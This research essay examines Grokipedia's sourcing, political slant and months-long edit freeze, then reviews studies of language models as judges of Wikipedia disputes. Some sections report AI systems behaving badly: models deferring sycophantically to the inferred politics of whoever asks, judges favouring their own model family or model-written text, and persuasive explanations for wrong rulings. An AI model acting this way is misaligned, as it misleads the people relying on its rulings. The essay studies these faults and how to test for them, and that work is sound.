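*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Grokipedia's sources at launch with Wikipedia's. The two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources and relied more on academic, government and user-generated ones, while Wikipedia relied more on news. A smaller share of Grokipedia's sources were reliable, and a larger share were unreliable, compared with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and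 the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

The researchers acknowledge that those 76 citations are a tiny fraction of the total. The reliability comparison also gives Wikipedia an advantage, because it relies partly on ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, who tend to remove the sources they rate badly. The researchers also used a separate set of reliability scores, so the result doesn't depend entirely on those editors' ratings. The result may have changed with Grokipedia's second version, released a month after the first, which cut the average article on a politician from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in one large sample.

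### What Grok adds

Adair would give Grok's writing a D but thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grok. His Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events, underplays some larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. He hasn't tried to improve it because Wikipedia's conflict of interest policy stops people from editing their own biographies. Grok searched obscure parts of the internet for material, and Adair says it adds context that Wikipedia often lacks and balance to articles that need it.

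DiResta and Robertson likewise describe many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well structured. Hadad and colleagues mapped which people and organisations did what to whom in articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They found largely the same story in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, although for some topics Grokipedia's opening paragraphs differed from Wikipedia's in how much they praised their subjects or emphasised conflict.

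These are good reasons to let a model look for missing material, but much weaker reasons to let it approve edits. A Wikipedia editor could take Grok's list of overlooked facts about Adair, discard the baseball career and add the rest, without giving Grok any power over the article.

### Political slant

Critics of Grokipedia often compare individual articles. For example, Wikipedia's introduction to its George Floyd article focuses on his murder and the protests that followed, while Grokipedia's focused on his criminal record and "riots causing billions in property damage", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk launches 'anti-woke' online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025). The contrast is striking, but anyone looking for such examples among almost 900,000 articles will find some.

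*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. Four models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. In both encyclopedias, the bias was more often in the politician's favour than against. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less so to social liberals, while Wikipedia favoured social liberals.

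Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, including Grok, whose ratings showed the smallest difference. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which might have favoured Wikipedia, so the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs. About 94% of the ratings kept the same direction.

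Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier instead of asking chatbots for an overall verdict. For each sentence, the classifier estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They defined a biography's lean as the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

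In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of 590 Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost exactly zero for Democrats. It looks as if Grok simply gives Republicans better treatment, but the politicians' voting records suggest something more complicated. Koch and Posztos took 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress and used a standard score that places each one on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive) according to their votes. In November, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed this pattern:

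shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

| Voting score | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | A very liberal Democrat | 0.05 to the left |
| −0.2 | A moderate Democrat | 0.02 to the right |
| 0 | A politician exactly in the middle | 0.07 to the right |
| 0.5 | A conservative Republican | 0.18 to the right |

The shift changes direction at a score of about −0.3. Shifts among Democrats on either side of that point cancel out, so their average hardly moved. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. That describes most of the pattern well, but a politician exactly in the middle also moves right by 0.067, about half as much as the average Republican, so there seems to be a general shift to the right as well as a stretch.

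The classifier also can't tell whether an author supports a view or only reports it. Wikipedia has a sentence saying that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion law. Grokipedia's version begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and that phrase alone raised the estimated probability that the author was conservative from almost 0 to almost 1. Some readers would find the phrase flattering, but it may just be accurate. People would have to read a sample of the sentences to find out how much of the difference between the two encyclopedias is praise and how much is extra detail about politicians' beliefs.

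It is also hard to tell whether the model or Musk's company is responsible for the slant. Grok may tend to describe politicians in their supporters' words, or the company may have trained or instructed it in a way that produces this result. Giving several models the same instructions and sources would help to separate the two explanations, because a tendency they all shared would be unlikely to come from the company.

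### Musk's influence

A New York Times analysis, cited by CJR, found that Musk had manipulated the Grok chatbot's responses case by case. That doesn't prove he has intervened in particular Grokipedia edits, and CJR says it is unclear how much he can affect Grok's decisions on the site. But Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

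Some articles about Musk's interests have raised suspicions. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood*, which is fairly sympathetic to the project, says even a fan of Musk would be skeptical of how the Tesla article treats the company's critics. Musk's own article credited his weight loss of about 20 pounds to intermittent fasting. Flattering details like these could come from an instruction to the model or from training on many admiring posts on X.

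Koch and Posztos tested more systematically whether Musk was using Grokipedia to help his political allies. They compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The first group's biographies shifted right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Grok hadn't edited the first group's articles more often during the campaign. The groups are small, so the test can't rule out a modest benefit, but it counts against a large one.

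An owner can have a great deal of influence without interfering with individual articles, because the company chooses how to train Grok and what instructions to give it. LSE Impact of Social Sciences' *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) argues that Grokipedia prioritizes Musk and people who pay for verification on X as sources. According to CJR, Grok's own suggestions also seemed to draw on topics trending on X, so one Musk company's platform influenced which articles another updated. Outsiders can't measure these effects well because much of the process is hidden.

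### The freeze

Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it, which is the clearest example of the operator's power. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an uncontroversial edit saying that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other users had already suggested the same edit, and their suggestions were waiting too.

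DiResta and Robertson then used Grokipedia's search box to find more than 300,000 of its most-viewed articles. In their sample, 34,519 articles had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. Before 24 April, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual suggestions. After that date it decided none, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting when the researchers published their findings in August. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 edits on 24 April and none afterwards.

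The articles had also stopped changing. The Internet Archive had saved about 480 of them both before and after that date, and none of their main text had changed.

Nearly all the suggestions were factual corrections, so spam doesn't explain the stoppage. A sudden flood of suggestions doesn't explain it either, because people submitted an average of 216 a week after April, which would add only about 3,000 to the queue by early August. Unless the two figures cover different sets of articles, most of the 13,002 suggestions must already have been waiting when reviewing stopped. Grok may have been falling behind on some articles even while it handled suggestions for others within minutes.

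DiResta and Robertson attribute 57.8% of the suggestions to Grok's automated accounts, well below the Tow Center's figure of more than three-quarters. Their data covered the site's whole history, including the early weeks, when people made most of the suggestions, and the spring, when Grok gradually stopped making them. They also looked mainly at popular articles, where people are more likely to suggest changes. The Tow Center used a live feed of edits from the whole site, and its data end in January, soon after Grok's activity surged. The freeze makes little difference, because leaving out those 3,000 or so later suggestions raises Grok's share by less than one percentage point.

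A small group of enthusiasts lost the most. Thirteen users had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. A frequent contributor wrote on X that someone from xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say what was happening.

The company had apparently stopped running the reviews, so a better model would not have helped these contributors. Grokipedia had no other reviewer, and only the company could restart the model. On Wikipedia, another volunteer can take over when one stops, although Wikipedia is also short of reviewers and about a third of its requests for comment go stale.

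Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) had argued that month that Wikipedia was "not ready for the Grokipedia threat". The threat is still fairly small. Grokipedia received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, and an analysis published in March found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. But because AI systems cite Grokipedia, an outdated article there can mislead people who have never visited the site.

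### The restart

Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September 2026, after a pause of more than five months. Version 0.3 was out by 1 October, according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This version had a new logo, a fuller homepage and a redesigned page of live edits, but the articles looked much the same.

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, a newsletter from Indicator, confirmed the restart and checked Grokipedia's articles on ten countries whose leaders had changed since April. Eight still gave the wrong head of government. For instance, Grokipedia listed Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia's editors had recorded the change on the day it happened.

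Ten articles are too few to estimate how much of Grokipedia is out of date, and the researchers chose countries where they expected problems. The check also tested the articles, not Grok's new decisions, so it can't show whether Grok's reviews have become more accurate since the restart. Still, the name of a head of government is among the easiest facts in an encyclopedia to verify, and the company could have had Grok update such facts before reopening.

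Other mistakes look more like the model's. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX reported the company's June IPO in its third paragraph but described it as a future event further down. Grok, or whatever process added the news, had updated one passage and left the later one unchanged.

The political pattern also persisted after the restart. When Koch and Posztos collected the biographies again on 8 November, the average shifts for the same Republicans and Democrats had barely changed since February.

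### Records of past decisions

Before the freeze, the company had made Grok's decisions harder to follow. In December 2025, a counter on the site showed 22,319 approved edits, but *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* couldn't establish what most of them were, which articles they had changed or who had suggested them. A public feed of edits was working on 12 January 2026 and had stopped by 5 March.

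On 14 March, much of the encyclopedia appears to have been rewritten at once. Each suggested edit was tied to a passage that the suggester had highlighted, and many of those passages no longer existed. Grokipedia's software then changed the status of accepted edits to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson discovered this by comparing the site with the Tow Center's older records. In launch week, people suggested ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, and all ten were approved. Nine now appear as rejected, although their changes seem to be in the article.

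This was a failure of ordinary software and the people responsible for it, not of Grok's judgement, but it makes that judgement harder to assess. If the 76.5% approval rate counts some of the relabelled edits as rejections, Grok originally approved more than 76.5%. A log that keeps each original decision and records later changes as separate entries would avoid the problem. Wikipedia's edit histories have worked roughly this way for years.

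According to an analysis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that DiResta and Robertson quote, Wikipedia's openness makes bias "visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation", while AI-generated reference works replace that process with "opaque, automated authorship". A decision is contestable if the people it affects can see it, its reasons and its history, and can have it reconsidered. Wikipedia can be slanted and still be contestable, because a reader who objects to a sentence can find out who added it and how they defended it.

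Visible bias isn't always corrected. The slant towards social liberals that Vlahos and colleagues' judges found in Wikipedia has survived years of public argument. Calling Grokipedia "opaque" is also slightly unfair, since Grok gives reasons for its decisions and many newspapers don't explain theirs. But anyone who now looks up the corrections to Prunella Scales's article will find a false claim that Grok rejected nine of them.

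## Whether model judges are biased and consistent

Grok gives reasons for its decisions on Grokipedia, but a model can give clear, sensible-sounding reasons for a bad ruling. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models and a group of people judge the same 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. They then showed readers some of the models' explanations without the answers. Where a model had disagreed with the human verdict, readers could tell which verdict it had reached from 87% of its explanations, while only 2% pointed to the human verdict.

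An editor who loses a dispute therefore can't tell whether the ruling was fair just by reading it closely. A better check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments, and see whether the ruling changes. Most researchers have run these tests on chatbot answers, not talk page arguments, so the results are more useful for knowing which faults to look for than for estimating how common those faults would be on Wikipedia.

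### Reversing the order of the arguments

A judge has position bias if it favours an argument because of where it appears. The swap test measures this by giving the judge every dispute twice, with the two sides in reverse order the second time.

Suppose a model rules on 100 disputes between two editors, and experienced closers have already agreed which editor has the better case in each. Reversing the order changes the model's verdict in 15 of them, so in those 15 it must be right once and wrong once. Suppose it is right both times in 70 of the other 85. Then:

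lowest possible score in one run = 70

highest possible score in one run = 70 + 15 = 85

average of the two runs = (70 + 70 + 15) / 2 = 77.5

A single run of the test could give any accuracy from 70% to 85%, depending on which editor's arguments the model read first in the 15 unstable disputes, so accuracy figures from single runs are unreliable. The losing editor in any of those disputes could also fairly complain that they would have won if the order had been reversed.

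Some verdicts may change because a model's answers vary from run to run. Running the model several times on each order would separate this random variation from position bias.

A strong model from 2025 could realistically change 15 verdicts in 100 when the order of each pair is reversed. The table shows the results when Mikhailov and colleagues reversed their pairs. Judges could also call a tie, so some changes were to or from a tie rather than from one side to the other.

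| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Switched sides | Moved to or from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.6% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 35.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) seems to contradict this, reporting negligible position bias in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models were comparing two identical answers, so a tie was the obvious verdict. The study also subtracted how often a model chose the second answer from how often it chose the first, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4 had no net preference for either position but still changed about one verdict in eight.

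Disputes that reach a request for comment are likely to be harder than average for a model. Position bias is strongest when the two options are close in quality, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, and reversing the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. The most consistent model had an error rate of 24.4%.

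Models also differ greatly in the direction and strength of the bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when shown pairs of summaries in both orders, chose the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

People may also favour the first answer they see. Leaving out ties, Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred the first answer in 58% to 64% of their judgements on every criterion except safety. The first answers may simply have been better, and to find out, human judges would need to take the swap test too. A single annotator labelled each pair before somebody reviewed it, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed.

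### Long and heavily formatted arguments

A judge has length bias if it prefers a longer argument when the extra words add nothing. Soumik tested for this by expanding answers to almost three times their length without improving them, so a fair judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 (0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) clearly preferred the padded answers. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12).

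Telling a judge to prefer short answers would be a poor remedy, because a longer argument is sometimes more complete. When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five models strongly favored an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Software could easily fix this by removing the formatting before a model reads a dispute.

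Human judges also prefer longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, while the models chose it 64.9% of the time. The gap in judgements of overall quality disappeared when the two answers were similar in length, but grew to about nine percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so not all of that gap is bias. On a talk page, though, even a modest preference for length and tidy formatting would favour editors who paste in generated comments, which tend to be longer than those people write.

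### Arguments that a model wrote

Models also seem to favor text written by models. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, but the models chose them between 77% and 95% of the time.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results to test whether the models favoured their own writing. The same five models had written and judged the texts, giving 25 writer-judge pairs for each kind of text. Żatuchin compared the five pairs in which a model judged its own text with the other 20. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the preference for their own work was 1.9 percentage points (95%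 confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models strongly preferred model-written text in general, and any extra preference for their own was much smaller.

Mikhailov and colleagues did find favouritism within model families. In nine of the twelve pairings they tested, a judge favoured answers from its own family by 5 to 11 percentage points more than expected. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain why their results differ. In *PRIMEAPE*, both answers in a pair came from models, so a general preference for model-written text couldn't favour either one, and narrower preferences had more influence.

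For Wikipedia, biases that models share are a harder problem than a model's bias toward its own writing. If an editor used Claude to write a comment, having GPT judge the dispute would prevent Claude from judging its own work, but GPT might favor the comment for much the same reasons Claude would.

Labels can also push a judge in the other direction, toward text marked as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between literary passages by a person and by an AI. They chose the AI's passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% with correct labels, and 62.7% with the labels reversed, a difference of 23 percentage points between correct and reversed labels.

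Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a much smaller effect in the model's own favour. The model graded records of an AI's bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that the AI was Claude. Hiding labels would remove both effects, but a judge could still respond to the writing style.

### Different rulings in different languages

A model should reach the same verdict if someone accurately translates a dispute and all its evidence. Different language editions of Wikipedia can still say different things, since each has its own editors, who may rely on different sources.

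*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with political parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties overall, and larger models leaned further, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more neutral. The results also changed with the language the researchers used.

Mikhailov and colleagues scored how well the models' verdicts matched people's on a scale from 0 to 100. The median model scored 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six languages. In Yoruba, three models agreed with people on safety only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner, while people usually saw no difference. The researchers warn that the sets of answers also differed between languages, so language alone may not explain these gaps. Still, a good average score in English is weak evidence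 of how a model would perform on the Yoruba Wikipedia.

Another problem arises when the two sides of a dispute use different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether judges prefer answers in widely used languages. Someone could test for this in a dispute by translating one side's quotations into English and seeing whether that side does better.

### Deference to the person asking

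A sycophantic model gives people the answers they seem to want. If it were an arbiter, whoever submitted a dispute would have an advantage.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. They varied only what the asker said about themselves. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

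| Who was asking | Share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The researchers suggest that models assume by default that the asker leans left. When asked what answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. They also usually guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. If models do assume a left-leaning asker, part of their measured political bias reflects a guess about the politics of the researchers testing them.

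These questions asked for opinions, and a model may defer less when it has to apply a sourcing rule to evidence. Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models. But the person who asks a model about a Wikipedia dispute will often be involved in it, and may begin by saying how long they have been trying to keep fringe claims out of the article. A simple test is to submit the same dispute once in each side's name and once with no names. The ruling should be the same all three times.

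### Political lean as people see it

A judge leans politically if it treats one side's claims more favourably than the evidence and rules justify. This lean is hard to measure because people disagree about what the evidence and rules justify. Researchers therefore measure things that are easier to count, and get very different answers.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of paired answers that 24 unnamed models gave to 30 political questions. According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant. People perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as roughly neutral on average. They saw the models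 from Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning.

On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the punishment deters crime, and people rated it left-leaning.

### The companies' own tests

Models look much more balanced in AI companies' tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts written from opposing political positions, such as requests to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and then the Republicans'. A model does well if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence.

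| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on this test without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, worded from different political positions, and looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

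The share of political responses that are biased could be much higher than 0.01%, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased (0.01% / 1%). If only 0.1% were political, up to 10% of those could be.

The companies and the public were also judging different things. A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty would score high on Anthropic's test, but it could still recommend abolition when someone asks what the country should do. The newer models may also be more balanced than the ones the public judged, since the public survey came out several months before either company's test.

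The companies also used different graders. Anthropic mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-5. When Anthropic checked some of its results with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test. The graders were consistent with each other, but they could still make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other noticeably more than with people.

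Two consistent graders can still interpret a rule differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. This contributed to a large disagreement about Llama 4's score.

### Why "neutral" has no agreed measure

Anthropic says there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without giving guidance on how to define or measure that bias.

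Wikipedia has its own definition of neutrality, which none of these tests measures. Suppose two people ask a model to help with an article on vaccines and autism, one arguing that vaccines cause autism and the other that they don't. If the model gave both the same depth and equally strong evidence, it would be even-handed in Anthropic's sense, but it would seriously breach Wikipedia's rule on due weight, because reliable sources overwhelmingly reject the link. An article that followed those sources might still seem slanted to some readers. Hall makes a similar point about the survey, noting that what people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct, and vice versa.

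The survey's remedy, telling the models to be neutral, has the same limitation. It made their answers seem less biased, and people trusted them more. The answers also used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. That suits a question about values, such as the death penalty, but in an article the same instruction could add doubt that isn't in the sources.

A model's political lean may also have unexpected effects on how it judges other people's writing. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. These errors could lead an arbiter to push neutral articles to the right and overlook extreme right-wing material, whereas a left-leaning model might be expected to see left-leaning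 text as neutral. A questionnaire about a model's own views wouldn't reveal these errors. A better test for Wikipedia would take real disputes, switch the parties or politicians involved while keeping the strength of the sources the same, and check whether the rulings switch too.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity whether a post is true

On X, people already use models as informal judges. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on the platform. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that people sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

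When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong. Their error rates on these posts therefore average at least 6.8%.

The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The bots did worse than the professionals, but the professionals often disagreed among themselves, so the bots' scores are better compared with 64% than with 100%.

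Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and weren't significantly different from the human figure. So a model's good result in a laboratory may not apply to the product people use. The evidence a model receives matters too. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that selected evidence helped in a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated.

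Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because more of those posts may have been inaccurate. Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* describes an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that human Community Notes contributors also flagged Republicans more often than Democrats.

Use of the bots was partisan as well, with people who asked Grok to check a post much more likely to be Republicans and those who asked Perplexity more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats react to it differently, while knowing that it came from Perplexity did not.

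Letting disputants choose their own judge would make this worse. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot over a right-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning bot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models became less persuasive when researchers warned people that the models were biased against their party. A ruling from Grok on an article about Musk might therefore fail to settle the dispute even if it were correct.

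### What repeated runs, several models and hidden names can fix

Repeated runs average out random variation but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for long arguments. Adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have been wrong on about 0.8% of pairs (0.38⁵), but on 8.9% of pairs all five agreed on a verdict that people had rejected. A majority vote of the five did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

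Hiding names means replacing editors' usernames with "Editor A" and "Editor B" and removing clues about their experience or politics. The editors should still know which model made the ruling, even if its name affects how much they trust it.

The table lists each remedy's likely effects. Some entries are inferences from how the remedy works and still need testing on real disputes.

| Fault | Repeated runs | Several models | Hidden names and labels |
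|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Reduce it | Reduce it | No effect |
| Position bias | Help only if the order is reversed | Help if the models favour different positions | No effect |
| Taste for length or formatting | No effect | Help little when models share it | No effect |
| Taste for model-written text | No effect | Help little when models share it | Remove the effect of labels but not of style |
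| Deference to the asker | No effect | Help little, since all six models tested deferred | Help if the asker's side is hidden too |
| Political lean | No effect | Help only if the models lean different ways | Prevent favouritism towards people but not towards positions |
| Different rulings by language | No effect | Help if some models handle the language better | No effect |

Combining remedies can noticeably increase models' agreement with human judges. Soumik had models score answers against set criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders, calling a tie if the verdicts conflicted. This raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model, reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study.

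An arbiter could similarly pass unstable verdicts to people. In the example of 100 disputes, the model would rule on 85 and leave 15 to volunteers. It would be right in 70 of its 85 rulings, or 82%. Its other 15 rulings would be wrong in both orders, so the swap test would not detect the errors.

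## Whether model mediation narrows contested views

A model that misjudges one dispute will probably misjudge similar ones in the same way, and if many editors rely on it, its habits could spread across Wikipedia. Critics of AI writing worry about homogenisation, a loss of variety in the views, sources or wording that survive in a body of text. Suppose that Wikipedia's articles on large dams report arguments between engineers, farmers and people whose villages the reservoirs flooded. The articles could lose variety in three ways:

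- Fewer views. The villagers' case disappears.
- More uniform wording. All three groups' arguments survive, but every article makes them in the same phrases and the same order.
- One judgement everywhere. Every article says the villagers were "resettled", not "displaced", because one model settled the question for all of them.

Losing a view usually does the most harm. Uniform wording matters less in an encyclopedia, where a fairly consistent style is desirable anyway. A judgement shared across articles is the hardest to notice, because each article can look reasonable on its own.

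Each loss has a likely cause. Models favour common views because those views fill more of their training text. If 90% of that text takes the engineers' side and the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will take their side 100% of the time. Training a model on raters' approval can make its wording more uniform, because raters tend to reward the same polished style. It can also teach the model to leave out whatever annoys people, like the robbery figure in the Community Notes example. When many communities use the same few models, the same judgement spreads across them.

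### One answer for 200 articles

Suppose 200 articles raise the same question of framing. In the first case, a separate panel of editors decides each one, and each panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the others decide:

average number of errors = 200 × 0.1 = 20

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from its average, so the panels would usually make between about 12 and 28 errors. In the second case, one model applies a single answer everywhere and has a 10% chance of being wrong. It makes either no errors or 200:

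average number of errors = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20

standard deviation = √(0.9 × 20² + 0.1 × 180²) = 60

Real panels aren't fully independent, because editors read the same policies and copy each other's decisions. If ρ is the correlation between any two panels' errors, the standard deviation is √(18 × (1 + 199ρ)).

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.02 | 9.5 |
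| 0.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.68 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 60 |

The 0.68 figure comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often copies of the same model made the same forecasting mistakes. Ten copies were only about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. Asking one model to rule separately on each article would therefore be only a little safer than applying one ruling to all of them.

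The single model does have advantages. It has a 90% chance of getting every article right, which the panels would almost never do, and if it is wrong, editors could correct all 200 errors with one decision. But they would first have to notice the mistake, which is harder when all the articles agree. If panels got 20 articles wrong, a reader or a tool like CLAIRE might notice that those articles contradict the other 180.

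Using several models helps only a little, as the shared errors of the judges in *PRIMEAPE* suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

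Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been weak, but the same pattern on Wikipedia could exclude a good but unusual source from every language edition.

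Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent judges, and on which models and questions one compares. For Wikipedia, the natural comparison is with separate groups of editors answering the same question, preferably in different language editions.

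### Variety in AI-assisted writing

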